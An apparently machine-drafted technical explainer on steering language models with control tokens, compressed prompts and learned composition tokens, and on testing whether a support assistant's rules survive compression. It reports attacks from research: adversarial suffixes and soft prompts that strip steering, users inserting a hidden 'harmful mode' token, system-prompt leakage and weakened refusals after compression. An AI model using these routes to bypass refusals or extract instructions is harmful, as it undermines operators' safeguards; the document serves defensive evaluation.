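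When Maini and colleagues used the tag only in fine-tuning, about 30 percent of harmful requests succeeded, compared with about 8 percent when they used it in pretraining. This agrees with Korbak and colleagues' result on a larger model. However, the timing of the tag may explain only part of the gap, because the model tagged only in fine-tuning had ordinary pretraining, while the other seems to have had the rewritten texts as well as the tag.

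In a follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when the tags were introduced. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on safe text only, then added the tags and rewritten texts after 0, 20 or 60 percent of the 600 billion tokens. Starting immediately generally gave the safest replies with Safe Beam Search, but a later start was often better with ordinary sampling, which ignores the tag. The early start probably helps the search because the model has more time to learn which text the tag goes with. Consistent with this, a simple classifier separated safe from harmful text most cleanly when it used the internal activations of models that had tags from the beginning.

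Against adversarial suffixes optimized for each model, however, Safe Beam Search worked best when the tags were added 20 or 60 percent of the way through training. Adding the tags early also made the search refuse somewhat more harmless requests, although more of the answers it gave were helpful. For a support assistant, needless refusals matter as much as rare harmful replies, so its developer would have to measure both.

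### A channel that text cannot write to

A control token normally travels in the same stream as the user's message. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain why it still gives more control than the message does. If f is the kind of text the model is continuing, an ordinary model's prediction is

p(next | text) = Σ_f p(next | text, f) · p(f | text)

The last factor is the model's estimate of what kind of text it is processing, and anyone who writes part of the text can shift it. Suppose a rude reply has a probability of 0.001 in polite text and 0.30 in rude text (these numbers are invented). With an ordinary customer, the model assigns a 1 percent probability to the conversation being a rude one, so a rude reply has a probability of about 0.004. After a stream of insults, the estimate rises to 50 percent and the probability of a rude reply rises to 0.15. If the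 operator supplies the token for polite text, the estimate is no longer part of the formula, and a rude reply has a probability of 0.001 in both cases.

For the same reason, anyone who can supply the token for rude text gets the 0.30 immediately. The token overrides evidence from the conversation, so they don't have to persuade the model of anything.

The protection is incomplete in practice because p(next | text, f) still depends on the text. When Korbak and colleagues tested models with adversarial prompts, unwanted content kept increasing through all ten rounds, even in the models trained with feedback.

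Castillo and colleagues moved the control signal out of the text and into a separate encoder in their model, Mancelle-3B. The part of the model that writes text can read from this encoder, but the text cannot change the encoder's contents. The model uses 844 labels instead of two. They come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down another model's activations into features that tend to correspond to recognizable kinds of content. Because the features cover so much, developers do not have to decide before training which behaviors they will want to control.

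For each segment of about 256 tokens, the signal lists some features that are present and some that are absent. Castillo and colleagues also spliced documents together, which made the next text hard to predict from the preceding text, so the model had to rely on the signal. Without steering, the model itself predicts the features of the next segment. To steer it, the operator blends these predictions with a chosen set of features. A small trained network can derive that set from a one-sentence description.

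To test the method, they steered models to express one of 50 concepts in each reply, then let attackers add text to the user's message to remove the concept. In one attack, a language model proposed up to eight suffixes for each concept. Mancelle-3B kept 88 to 92 percent of its score for expressing the concept. Two stronger open models of similar size, given the instruction in an ordinary prompt, kept 26 and 19 percent.

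Pythia-2.8B is a fairer comparison. Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned this older model on the same steered conversations, with the steering instruction in its prompt. It kept 85 percent of its score under this attack, so training a model to follow such instructions may provide much of the protection. The separate channel mattered more against stronger attacks. An attacker model trained by reinforcement learning removed 21 of 47 concepts from the fine-tuned Pythia and 2 of 37 from Mancelle-3B. Against optimized soft prompts, the fine-tuned Pythia kept at most 42 percent of its score and Mancelle-3B kept 81 percent. Of two 400-million-parameter models trained on the same data, the one with the separate channel also did better.

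The channel does not protect against someone who can write directly into the model's internal layers, since doing so removed most of the steering. The tests measured whether a model keeps a concept in its replies. They did not test whether it can keep something out, which the shop's price rule requires.

Mancelle-3B scored 35.0 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 38.6 for a fine-tuned Pythia and 57.0 for one of the stronger open models. Castillo and colleagues attribute the gap with Pythia to repeating 54 billion tokens of text almost ten times. They did so partly because labeling enough fresh text for the whole run would have taken about half as much computing as the pretraining itself. Korbak and colleagues' two labels need only a small classifier, which takes little computing by comparison.

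### One model with several safety modes

Developers can also add control tokens to a finished model. Si, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-8B at the Chinese company 360, in *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*. For each of about 11,000 safety-related requests, they had the model write a safe and constructive reply, a harmful reply, and a refusal. Then they fine-tuned it on all three kinds of reply in a single stage, with a different token in the system prompt for each kind. The token for harmful replies is for internal testing, and the token for refusals is for requests that a separate filter has flagged.

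On five English test sets, the constructive mode scored 97.55 out of 100 for safe and helpful replies, practically the same as a two-stage method with direct preference optimization (97.58) and well above the original model (78.29). The modes were not equally reliable:

| Selected mode | Constructive replies | Harmful replies | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive | 95.8% | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| Harmful | 31.8% | 67.8% | 0.4% |
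| Refusal | 11.4% | 0.0% | 88.6% |

Some constructive replies in the harmful mode answer harmless questions, for which a harmful reply would make little sense. But an operator who relies on the refusal mode to block dangerous requests would still get a safe answer instead of a refusal about one time in nine.

The tokens are random eight-character strings that the server inserts and users never see. Si and colleagues also trained a version with additional tokens for US and Chinese safety policies. In English, this version scored 97.45 with the right tokens, 93.97 without a system prompt and 90.83 with a random string, so a wrong guess does not activate the harmful mode. But a mistyped token is worse than none, and an operator might not notice the mistake.

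Keeping the string secret stops users from triggering the harmful mode, but it also means an outside auditor without the string would be unlikely to find that mode by testing. Si and colleagues distinguish their tokens from backdoors, which are hidden triggers for harmful behavior, because the operator knows about the tokens and uses them openly within a secure system. *Beyond Static Alignment* (2026) describes an alternative in which the operator writes the safety settings in ordinary language, so anyone with access to the system prompt can read them.

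### Choices that decide what the token means

A model trained with control tokens assigned by a classifier also learns the classifier's mistakes. Suppose 1 percent of the sentences in the training text are rude, and the classifier catches 90 percent of these but also flags 2 percent of the polite ones. Of 10,000 sentences, 288 get the "bad" token, and 198 of them are polite. The other 9,712 get the "good" token, and 10 of them are rude. A model that learned these labels perfectly would write a rude sentence about once in a thousand with the "good" token, and a polite one more than two thirds of the time with the "bad" token.

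A test can easily miss such errors. Korbak and colleagues scored their models' output with the same tools that had labeled the training text, so any kind of toxicity the classifier overlooks would have gone unnoticed in both the labeling and the scoring. A developer should check the output with a different classifier or human judges.

A strict threshold keeps more rude sentences out of the "good" text but puts more harmless ones in the "bad" text, which can make the model avoid whole subjects. Korbak and colleagues tried several thresholds for each task and chose one based on the resulting models' output and distance from GPT-3. Maini and colleagues scored each passage with two classifiers and used the higher risk score, accepting more false alarms to miss less unsafe text. Too many false alarms could make the shop's assistant avoid any mention of complaints, because complaints and rude language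 often occur together.

The developer also has to leave some text unlabeled for the model to work without labels. Gao and colleagues put each document's web address before its text and trained 1.6-billion-parameter models on 160 billion tokens. They then tested the models on ten benchmarks without addresses.

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| No addresses | 55.7 |
| Addresses on every document | 50.3 |
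| Addresses on 90 percent, mixed throughout | 56.4 |
| Addresses for the first 90 percent of training, then none | 56.7 |

When training ended with a short phase of unlabeled text, the labels improved the model and could still steer it. Putting Wikipedia's address before the prompt made the model's output much less toxic. The model answered 54.7 percent of commonsense questions correctly with no address, 60.9 percent with a trivia site's address, and 53.6 percent with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Replacing each address with a random string during training left the average benchmark score unchanged, so the labels help the model learn by grouping texts, and meaningful names are not essential.

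*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found, in experiments with artificial languages, that models trained with labels were worse at inferring the hidden properties of a text from a short passage. This inference is the factor p(f | text) in the formula above, and training does less to develop it when a label always supplies the answer. Labeling only part of the text reduces the risk. Korbak and colleagues mention later work on Google's PaLM 2 in which control tokens worked well against toxicity when added to only a fraction of the data.

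Finally, the operator has to decide who may insert the token. If the server converts a user's typed characters into control tokens, any customer can switch the support assistant to "bad", so the server has to treat those characters as ordinary text or remove them. A random string is hard to guess, but it stops protecting the model once somebody leaks it, and the operator can replace it only by retraining the model. A separate channel like Mancelle-3B's removes the problem for typed text. None of these measures helps once the weights are public, because anyone who runs the model can supply any token.

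## Testing whether every rule in the prompt survived

Most of the scores reported so far are for whole replies or final answers, so a compressed prompt could score well even if it had lost one of its rules. To check whether every rule survived, a developer has to test each one separately. The developer splits the prompt into rules, writes queries that trigger each one, and runs the model on those queries with no prompt, with the full prompt and with the compressed form. This test works whether the prompt was compressed into learned tokens, an adapter or the model's full weights.

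### Listing the rules

The shop's five rules are easy to list, but other parts of its prompt may act as rules too. If every sample reply opens by repeating the order number, the model will probably do the same. The shop may want to keep that behavior even though the prompt doesn't include it as a written rule.

A language model can draft the list of rules to test. *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to extract rules from 22 prompts. Each rule had to be concrete, independent of the others and checkable from the output. A second model rated 89 percent of the rules as having a basis in the prompt. Others filled gaps in the prompts. For example, one prompt for sorting news articles did not specify whether an article could have more than one category, so GPT-5 supplied its own rule. Such gaps are worth closing before compression, when a correction takes a minute of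 editing rather than a training run.

A rule missing from the extracted list is worse than an invented one, because nobody will test it. To look for omissions, Sharma and colleagues rebuilt each prompt from a description of its task and the extracted rules, then compared how often the original and rebuilt prompts led to violations. Agreement averaged 96.8 percent. But two prompts can lead to violations equally often for different reasons, so a person should still check the list against the original prompt.

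The tool's automatic judge receives the prompt and the output but not the user's input, so it could not check whether a reply is in the customer's language. The shop's tester has to give the judge the customer's message as well.

### Writing the queries

Testing each rule requires queries that trigger it and similar queries that do not. The second group is needed because distillation can make a model apply an instruction too widely, as happened in Snell and colleagues' experiment with changed facts.

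| Rule | Query that triggers it | Similar query for comparison | Way to score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply in the customer's language | A return request in Portuguese | An English question about a product with a Portuguese name | Language detector |
| Stay under 120 words | A request to compare six coffee machines in detail | A question that needs one sentence | Word count |
| Never reveal internal prices | "What do you pay your supplier for this lamp?" | "How much is this lamp?" | Search for the internal prices, then a judge |
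| Refuse legal advice | "Can I sue you over the late delivery?" | "Can I return this? It came late." | Judge |
| Hand angry customers to a human | A furious message about a third broken parcel | A calm message about the same parcel | Record of handovers |

The request to compare six coffee machines uses Sharma and colleagues' method for making tests harder. They reverse each rule, here to "write a long reply", and then write a query that invites the reversed behavior. On all four models they tested, these queries caused more violations than queries written from the original rules, and the increase was largest on the most capable model. With easy queries, a good model could appear to have kept a rule that it follows only when the query doesn't invite it to do otherwise.

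The tester then runs all the queries under the three conditions with the same sampling settings. The run with no prompt shows how much of the behavior the model has by default. Most models answer a Portuguese message in Portuguese without being told to, so doing so is weak evidence that a rule requiring it survived compression.

Running the model without the prompt can be a misleading baseline for the rule against revealing internal prices. If those prices appear only in the prompt's product background, a model without the prompt cannot reveal them and will seem to follow the rule perfectly. A better baseline is the full prompt with only that rule deleted, which shows what the model does when it has the prices but no instruction to keep them secret.

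### Queries that training did not cover

The easiest test uses new queries from the same source as the training queries. Bhargava and colleagues distilled several instructions into adapters using questions from the SQuAD benchmark, and came within 8 percent of the prompted model on held-out questions. Customers will also send messages unlike any training query, such as a pasted invoice, a poem or a question about the weather, and the rules on language and length apply to these too.

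Ye and colleagues also tested their distilled models on IFEval, which differs from the training queries. It is a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. Models trained with on-policy distillation scored higher than those trained with standard distillation. These scores measure how well the models kept a general ability to follow instructions, but not whether they followed the medical or safety prompt on unfamiliar questions, which a tester also needs to know.

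Long conversations are a separate problem because even a written prompt loses influence as a conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy on a single constraint fell by more than 11 percent over a long conversation, and by more than 40 percent when the model had to follow several constraints at once. *ContextEcho* (2026), which covers 23 models in long coding sessions, reports that compacting the conversation into a summary did not reliably undo the drift.

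The tester should therefore compare the compressed form with the full prompt at the same points in the conversation, such as the first, tenth and thirtieth messages. Compression could make the drift better or worse. One explanation for drift is that the system prompt receives less attention as other text accumulates. If this is right, a prompt distilled into the weights should drift less than a text prompt. Bhargava and colleagues report that distillation reduced this forgetting on a persona-drift benchmark. A learned token, however, must still compete with the conversation for attention, and it occupies only one position. Dong and colleagues' role-play queries averaged about 26 tokens, so their results provide little evidence about how well a learned token works by the thirtieth message.

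Some customers will also push against the rules. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, gave seven models 38 research briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints, and asked for a proposal. In one condition, the user then demanded changes over six turns, such as more novelty or one more component. In another, the user only wrote "Continue." Adherence, scored from 0 to 4, was about 0.3 points lower under pressure than with the neutral message, so a long conversation without pressure does not replace a test with it.

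When Kruthof asked the models for the constraints during the conversation, they restated them with 97 percent accuracy, so they had not forgotten them. Yet the share of pressured runs in which a model could restate the constraints but did not fully respect them ranged from 7.9 percent for GPT-5.4 to 93.4 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. In most of these cases, the judge considered a constraint stretched rather than plainly broken. The shop's tester therefore can't tell whether the assistant obeys its rules by asking it to list them. Similarly, a learned token's ability to reproduce its prompt word for word doesn't show that the model will obey that prompt.

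In Kruthof's data, human raters marked 27 of 486 constraint checks as outright violations, and the automatic judge marked none of them. Two judges also scored the same runs about half a point apart, but they agreed on how much adherence fell under pressure. This suggests using one judge for all three conditions and relying more on differences between conditions than on the scores themselves. The judge may still understate those differences. On 67 runs that people also rated, adherence fell by 1.11 points in the human ratings and 0.42 in the judge's. For rules that depend on judgment, such as the one about angry customers, people should rate at least a sample of the replies.

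### Whether the token or the query carries the control

A compressed form can pass every test described so far without affecting the model's answers. This can happen when training has changed the model's weights, as with Liu and colleagues' policy numbers or Shopify's joint training of weights and tokens. The model may have learned to apply the rules to any of the shop's usual questions, whatever token comes with it. This cannot happen if the developer trained only input vectors, because removing them leaves the original model.

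Snell and colleagues ran an experiment that distinguishes the two possibilities. They gave each of four classification tasks a number. The teacher received the written instruction, the student received only the number, and both received the text to classify. After one round of distillation, they shuffled the numbers among the tasks and distilled again, so the student had to replace the pairings it had learned. They then measured accuracy on each task twice, once with its new number and once with a wrong one. If the number determines which task the student performs, a wrong number should make it perform a different task and get the original one wrong.

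They also compared training on separate inputs, where each number appeared only with texts from its own task, with training on mixed inputs, where it appeared with texts from all four tasks.

| Model | Accuracy with the right number | Accuracy with a wrong number |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher with the written instruction | 81 | – |
| Student before distillation | 49 | 48 |
| Student trained on separate inputs | 68 | 61 |
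| Student trained on mixed inputs | 70 | 16 |

For the student trained on separate inputs, a wrong number lowered the score by only 7 points. It had mostly learned to recognize the kind of text, which was enough to tell the tasks apart during training. The student trained on mixed inputs could not identify the task from the text, and a wrong number lowered its score by 54 points. A tester who tried only the right numbers would have seen scores of 68 and 70 and judged the two students about equal.

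The shop can run the same test if one model serves both customers and staff. The tester swaps the identifiers, sending customer questions with the staff identifier and staff questions with the customer one, and checks that the model follows the rules for the identifier it was given. If it doesn't, the developer should pair each identifier with both kinds of question during training.

### What an average hides

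Suppose a prompt has 50 rules, the tester checks each with the same number of queries, and the full prompt succeeds on all of them. If compression removes one rule and leaves the other 49 intact, the average success rate is still 98 percent, which many readers would take to mean the copy is nearly perfect.

The delivery company DoorDash nearly accepted a shortened prompt that was missing a necessary rule. Vashisht, Hu and Yang (2026), in *Reproducible Evaluation as the Substrate for Safe Prompt Compression in Production Agents*, describe an automated search for shorter wordings of the company's 36,336-token prompt for a merchant assistant. One candidate dropped a passage on which store identifier to use. A check on a sample of tasks rejected it, but a later candidate with the same deletion passed because its sample contained no task that needed the passage. Another check searched for the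 rule's wording and found a duplicate elsewhere in the prompt. Only a separate test of the assistant's sales skill revealed that the skill's score had fallen from 0.90 to 0.00.

Vashisht and colleagues' answer is to let no average compensate for a broken rule. Their search ranks each candidate by

fitness = 0 if it breaks a mandatory rule, otherwise score − ε · (tokens / number of test tasks)

with ε set to one millionth, so that length only decides between candidates with equal scores. The final prompts were 3.5 to 7.6 percent shorter, with no detectable loss of correctness on any of three models. They are still text, and the savings are tiny next to those from learned tokens. But a developer could use the same gate to choose among several training runs of a soft prompt.

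A percentage of the full prompt's score can mislead in another way, because it gives the compressed form credit for what the model does with no prompt. On grade-school mathematics, Dong and colleagues' single token kept 98.6 percent of the full prompt's score on the 1-billion-parameter Llama. The model scored 42.01 with no prompt, 42.97 with the token and 43.57 with the full prompt, so the share of the prompt's effect recovered is

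(42.97 − 42.01) / (43.57 − 42.01) = 0.96 / 1.56 ≈ 62 percent

For role-play on Qwen3 4B, the share of the score is almost the same, at 98.3 percent, but there the prompt makes a large difference:

(92.87 − 38.75) / (94.50 − 38.75) = 54.12 / 55.75 ≈ 97 percent

The second result is much stronger evidence that a token can replace a prompt. The first could be mostly noise, because the prompt changes the score by only 1.56 points. Dong and colleagues' five training runs for that token scored between 42.68 and 43.14, so the token reproduced anywhere from 43 to 72 percent of the prompt's effect. When a prompt barely changes a score, the tester cannot tell from that score whether compression worked and needs queries on which the prompt matters more.

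In five of Dong and colleagues' other six results, the token kept about 97 percent or more of the prompt's effect. The exception is role-play on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, where the token kept 95.5 percent of the score but only 65 percent of the effect, or 58 percent with the Qwen model as judge. This shortfall is harder to dismiss as noise because the prompt's effect there is 9 points with one judge and 26 with the other. Averaged over all eight results, the token kept 91 percent of the effect.

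For a single rule, the tester can calculate the share the same way from that rule's compliance rates. The tester should also report the raw rates, because a share of 95 percent could mean that the assistant reveals an internal price in one conversation out of twenty.

### How many queries each rule needs

If a rule fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01 and n = 300, this is about 0.049, so a tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1 percent. This upper bound is roughly 3/n, so 30 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 10 percent, and lowering the bound to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000.

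A 1 percent bound on the failure rate may not be good enough. If the shop handles a million requests and one in a thousand is about internal prices, a 1 percent failure rate would mean ten disclosures. Far more failures would be acceptable for the word limit, so the tester should set a separate maximum failure rate for each rule before looking at the results.

The trials also have to differ from each other. Three hundred replies to one question about wholesale prices show how reliably the assistant handles that question, but another wording might still get it to reveal them. The bound holds only for the kind of queries in the test, so a test that uses only polite questions can't show how the assistant would respond to a customer who insists.

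The 95 percent confidence applies to each rule separately. If each of a long prompt's 50 rules failed 1 percent of the time, two or three of them would, on average, still pass all 300 trials. To be 95 percent confident in all the bounds together, the tester needs about 690 clean trials per rule for 50 rules, or about 460 per rule for the shop's five rules.

The full prompt sometimes fails too, so the tester may want to compare its failure rate with the compressed prompt's instead of looking for zero failures. This takes more queries. If the full prompt breaks a rule 1 percent of the time, the tester needs about 770 queries with each prompt to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 3 percent.

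When a rule fails the test, the developer can put it back into the prompt as text or add training queries for it and retrain. Either change can affect the other rules, so the tester has to repeat the whole test. Some failures arise only when the developer combines several learned tokens, so those combinations need their own tests.

### Which rules go first

Few studies of learned tokens report results for separate rules. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) reports them for a cruder form of compression that learns no tokens. The server computes the prompt's keys and values as usual, then drops some of the cached entries. The paper tests five ways of choosing which entries to drop, using IFEval instructions on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

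Compliance fell faster for some instructions than for others. When a prompt contained several instructions and few entries were missing, Llama 3 almost always followed the ones about which language to use, but compliance with them fell quickly as more entries were dropped. Chen and colleagues see two causes. Some instructions depend heavily on a few entries that carry most of the meaning, and most of the methods drop more entries from some instructions than from others. The second cause probably explains why compliance fell sooner in prompts with several instructions than in prompts with one.

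They then tested a case much like the shop's price rule. Each system prompt began with an order to keep the instructions secret, followed by a customer-service task. With most of the methods, the model still performed the task well at high compression, but it increasingly revealed its instructions when a user asked it to repeat them. A test with only ordinary customer questions would have found almost nothing wrong.

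Leakage rose as the methods dropped more entries, then fell again at the highest compression because the model had lost the instructions themselves and could no longer reveal them. Similarly, an assistant with a heavily compressed prompt may pass a test of the price rule only because compression removed the internal prices, in which case it has probably lost much of the other product background too. The tester should check both product knowledge and secrecy at several compression ratios.

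The order of the instructions made a large difference. When the secrecy rule came last, the model quickly got worse at following the task instruction instead. Three of the five methods favor later text, and one of these keeps only the first few tokens and the most recent ones. Another method dropped entries from both instructions almost evenly but dropped the wrong ones, so the model followed both poorly.

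Chen and colleagues propose two fixes. One is a whitelist: the developer marks words that the server must never drop, here the core of the secrecy rule. The other, which they call fair eviction, gives every instruction the same share of what remains. If instructions X and Y have n_X and n_Y tokens, the server keeps b_X and b_Y entries such that

b_X / n_X = b_Y / n_Y

Each fix's score is the average of the gain in task accuracy and the reduction in leakage, both on a scale from 0 to 1, with 40 to 70 percent of the entries removed. Both fixes helped with every method. The scores were 0.17 to 0.22 for the method that keeps only the first and latest tokens, and 0.001 to 0.12 for the others.

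A developer cannot apply either fix directly to a learned token, because no part of the vector belongs to a particular rule. The nearest equivalent is to include enough training queries for every rule. The results also do not show whether the order of rules in a written prompt affects which ones survive distillation. A developer could test this by distilling the prompt twice, with the rules in opposite orders, and comparing the scores for each rule.

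### Refusals that no prompt asks for

A model also follows rules from its training, such as refusing to explain how to commit fraud. The shop relies on these refusals without mentioning them in its prompt, so they belong on the tester's list too.

*Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, by Nguyen and Lin, shows that compression can weaken refusals. They used two encoders, the In-context Autoencoder and ARC-Encoder, to turn entire user requests into vectors, and the model answered from the vectors alone. The table gives the share of 156 harmful requests that each model refused.

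| Model | Encoder | Request as text | Compressed request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | In-context Autoencoder | 62.82% | 10.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | In-context Autoencoder | 97.44% | 85.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | ARC-Encoder | 20.51% | 8.97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ARC-Encoder | 96.15% | 36.54% |

The models answered nearly all harmless requests whether the prompt was text or compressed. With the compressed prompt, refusals also fell on two established sets of harmful requests, though sometimes by less. On AdvBench, for example, Llama 3.1 8B refused 93.46 percent of requests with the text prompt and 70.19 percent with the compressed one.

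The study offers an explanation, based on the two models with the In-context Autoencoder. For each layer, it fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether it will refuse. With h as the activations at the last token of the request and w as the probe's weights, the product

s = w · h

measures how strongly the model's internal state points toward refusal. For harmful requests that the model refused as text, s was clearly positive. When the same requests were compressed, it fell below zero, close to the values for requests that the model answers. The vectors apparently carried the meaning of the request without the features that normally set off a refusal.

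The proposed repair, Memory Steering, adds a refusal signal to the compressed request before the model reads it. To find the signal, the study compressed each sample request twice, once as it was and once with a remark that it violated the safety guidelines. The average difference in vector k is Δₖ. A small classifier then estimates the probability pₖ that the vector contains something unsafe, and the vector mₖ becomes

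mₖ + α · pₖ · Δₖ

where α sets the strength. The next table gives refusal rates on the two established sets of requests, with α = 2 for the repair.

| Model and requests | Text | Compressed | Compressed and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2, AdvBench | 62.69% | 20.38% | 81.15% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2, HarmBench | 57.5% | 16.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, AdvBench | 99.62% | 90.96% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B, HarmBench | 99.0% | 77.0% | 97.5% |

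After the repair, the models still refused almost no harmless requests. Without the factor pₖ, they refused many, especially Llama 2. A judge rated at least 79 percent of the repaired models' replies to harmless requests as good as or better than the unrepaired models' replies. The repair shows that the models can still refuse a compressed request, but it does not prove that the missing signal was the original cause. The repair also needs a fixed number of vectors, which ARC-Encoder does not produce, so the study has no repair for the fall from 96.15 to 36.54 percent.

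These results do not transfer directly to a distilled system prompt. The study compressed whole user requests, using encoders trained to reconstruct the text, not to preserve the model's replies. The shop compresses only the developer's prompt, so a customer's harmful request still reaches the model as ordinary text and can trigger a refusal. Distillation also trains on the prompted model's replies, so it can preserve refusals if the training queries include requests that call for them. The tester can check this with the usual three runs, sending the same harmful requests with no prompt, the full prompt and the compressed prompt.

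## Combining, nesting and negating learned tokens

If a developer compresses each instruction into its own token, they can add or drop one without retraining the rest, much like editing sentences in a text prompt. But each token was trained to work alone, and two used together may have less effect than either has alone. Combined tokens should be compared with the same instructions written as text, which also fail more often as their number grows.

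### How written instructions fail together

In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) put between 1 and 20 instructions into one prompt and used software to check how many of them each reply followed. They drew the instructions at random from a set of 22 on format, length, wording and content. They tested three models, all older than today's strongest. The table gives the share of instructions that each model followed when asked for advice.

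| Instructions in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| 5 | 83% | 82% | 85% |
| 16 | 62% | 54% | 26% |
| 20 | 60% | 43% | 20% |

If the instructions had not affected each other, the share would have stayed at about 96 percent. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because the two instructions contradict each other in 15 of the 231 possible pairs. For example, no reply can be both under 50 words and over 150. With 20 of the 22 instructions in the prompt, even a perfect model could follow only a little over 80 percent of them.

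The rest of the loss comes from models failing to follow instructions that are compatible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 26 of the 216 pairs that a reply could satisfy far more often than its results on single instructions would predict. For example, it always wrote exactly five bullet points or added a section listing its assumptions when given either instruction alone, but it never did both when a prompt asked for both. GPT-5-mini had slightly fewer such conflicts than the other two models, yet its results fell furthest. The number of instructions therefore seems to matter too, so a developer who has tested every pair still has to test the full set.

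### An early test with two compressed prompts

Wingate and colleagues tried joining compressed prompts in 2022. They compressed a text about cats and a text full of negative remarks into 32 vectors each, then had a GPT-2 model continue the words "I thought the movie was" 100 times under each condition. With no prompt, none of the continuations mentioned cats and a fifth were negative.

| Prompts | Cats, cat prompt alone | Cats, both prompts | Negative, negative prompt alone | Negative, both prompts |
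|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Compressed | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.76 |

The compressed cat prompt lost two thirds of its effect when joined with the compressed negativity prompt, while the written version lost only a sixth. The negativity prompt kept slightly more of its effect in compressed form than in written form, although with 100 samples that difference could be chance. Wingate and colleagues counted the two properties separately, so their figures don't show how many continuations were both negative and about cats.

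The interference probably has at least two causes. Attention weights add up to one, so a second prompt takes some of the weight that the first would have received. Each compressed prompt was also alone at the start of the input during training, so when two are joined, one of them is in an unfamiliar position. Later methods try to solve these problems by training a special token to join prompts, or by varying what comes before each prompt during training.

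### A learned token for "and"

In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) trained a composition token that stands for "and". They used 15 behaviors that software can check, such as replying in French, using 50 to 70 words, or writing everything in lowercase.

The first stage trains one token for each behavior. The teacher receives a question x followed by the written instruction, in one of ten wordings, and the student receives the question followed by the token b. The token starts as the average of the instruction's word embeddings, and training minimizes the usual distillation loss.

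In the second stage, they freeze the behavior tokens as well as the model and train only the composition token c, which starts as a vector of zeros. The teacher now reads two instructions, and the student reads the two matching tokens with c between them:

loss = D( p(y | x, instruction 1, instruction 2) ‖ p(y | x, b₁, c, b₂) ) + 0.5 · Σ cos²(c, b)

The sum runs over the behavior tokens used in this stage. A squared cosine is zero when two vectors are at right angles, so the second term discourages c from becoming another version of "French" or "lowercase". Freezing the behavior tokens is important for a similar reason. If they could change, each might adapt to the tokens it was paired with in training, and a token added later would not have adapted in this way. With everything else fixed, c has to learn something that works for all the pairs.

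This stage used pairs drawn from 11 of the 15 behaviors. The other four (German, title case, 70 to 90 words, and three sentences) have their own tokens, but the composition token was never trained with them. A combination counts as unseen if it includes at least one of these four. Training never included three behaviors at once.

The next table comes from the paper's main comparison of methods, on Qwen3-8B. A reply succeeds only if it satisfies every requested behavior. Success rates are averages over all possible orders, and order variance is the largest difference in success rate between any two orders, in percentage points.

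| Method | Seen pairs | Unseen pairs | Seen triples | Unseen triples | Order variance, pairs | Order variance, triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 90.7% | 71.8% | 83.7% | 54.0% | 7.8 | 18.1 |
| Tokens side by side | 81.3% | 62.1% | 59.6% | 33.2% | 25.3 | 55.8 |
| Tokens joined by the word "and" | 82.9% | 66.4% | 68.8% | 47.1% | 12.9 | 40.7 |
| Tokens joined by the composition token | 90.9% | 76.9% | 83.1% | 59.5% | 5.3 | 25.5 |
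| Composition token and written instructions | 92.2% | 76.3% | 87.9% | 62.9% | 4.4 | 15.2 |
| Merged adapters | 81.5% | 44.8% | 58.4% | 17.6% | – | – |

On the 11 behaviors used to train the composition token, single tokens succeed 94.7 percent of the time. If joining them caused no interference, about 0.947² = 90 percent of pairs and 0.947³ = 85 percent of triples would succeed. Combinations joined by the composition token come very close to both figures, while tokens placed side by side fall well short, especially in triples. The word "and" helps, but much less than the composition token.

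Every method does worse on unseen combinations, even written instructions, which involved no training, so the four held-out behaviors are harder in themselves. For instance, title case is awkward in German because German capitalizes all its nouns. The composition token still scores about five points higher than written instructions on these combinations, but two in five replies to an unseen combination of three behaviors break at least one instruction.

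Written instructions are less sensitive than learned tokens to order in triples. The paper's comparison across models gives somewhat lower order variances for triples on the same model, 21.2 for tokens and 15.1 for text, but text still varies less. A developer can test every order and keep the best one. With the best order for each unseen triple, tokens succeeded 70.7 percent of the time on average and written instructions 63.9 percent. These figures are slightly inflated because the same prompts were used to choose the order and to score it. The number of orders to test also grows quickly, from 6 for three tokens to 120 for five.

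Radevski and colleagues trained one adapter per behavior with the same distillation loss, then merged the adapters by randomly dropping some of each one's weights, scaling up the rest and averaging the results. On seen combinations, the merged adapters work about as well as tokens placed side by side, but they do much worse on unseen ones. Averaging doesn't depend on the order of the behaviors, so the merged adapters have no order variance.

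The right-angle term matters less than the composition token itself. On Qwen3-4B, adding the term raised success on unseen pairs from 55.2 to 70.8 percent when the composition token started as the word "and", but only from 66.9 to 69.1 percent when the token started at zero. Changing the term's weight from 0.5 to 0.25 or 1.0 gave worse results than leaving the term out, so a developer who copies the method should try several weights.

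### Other models and a fourth behavior

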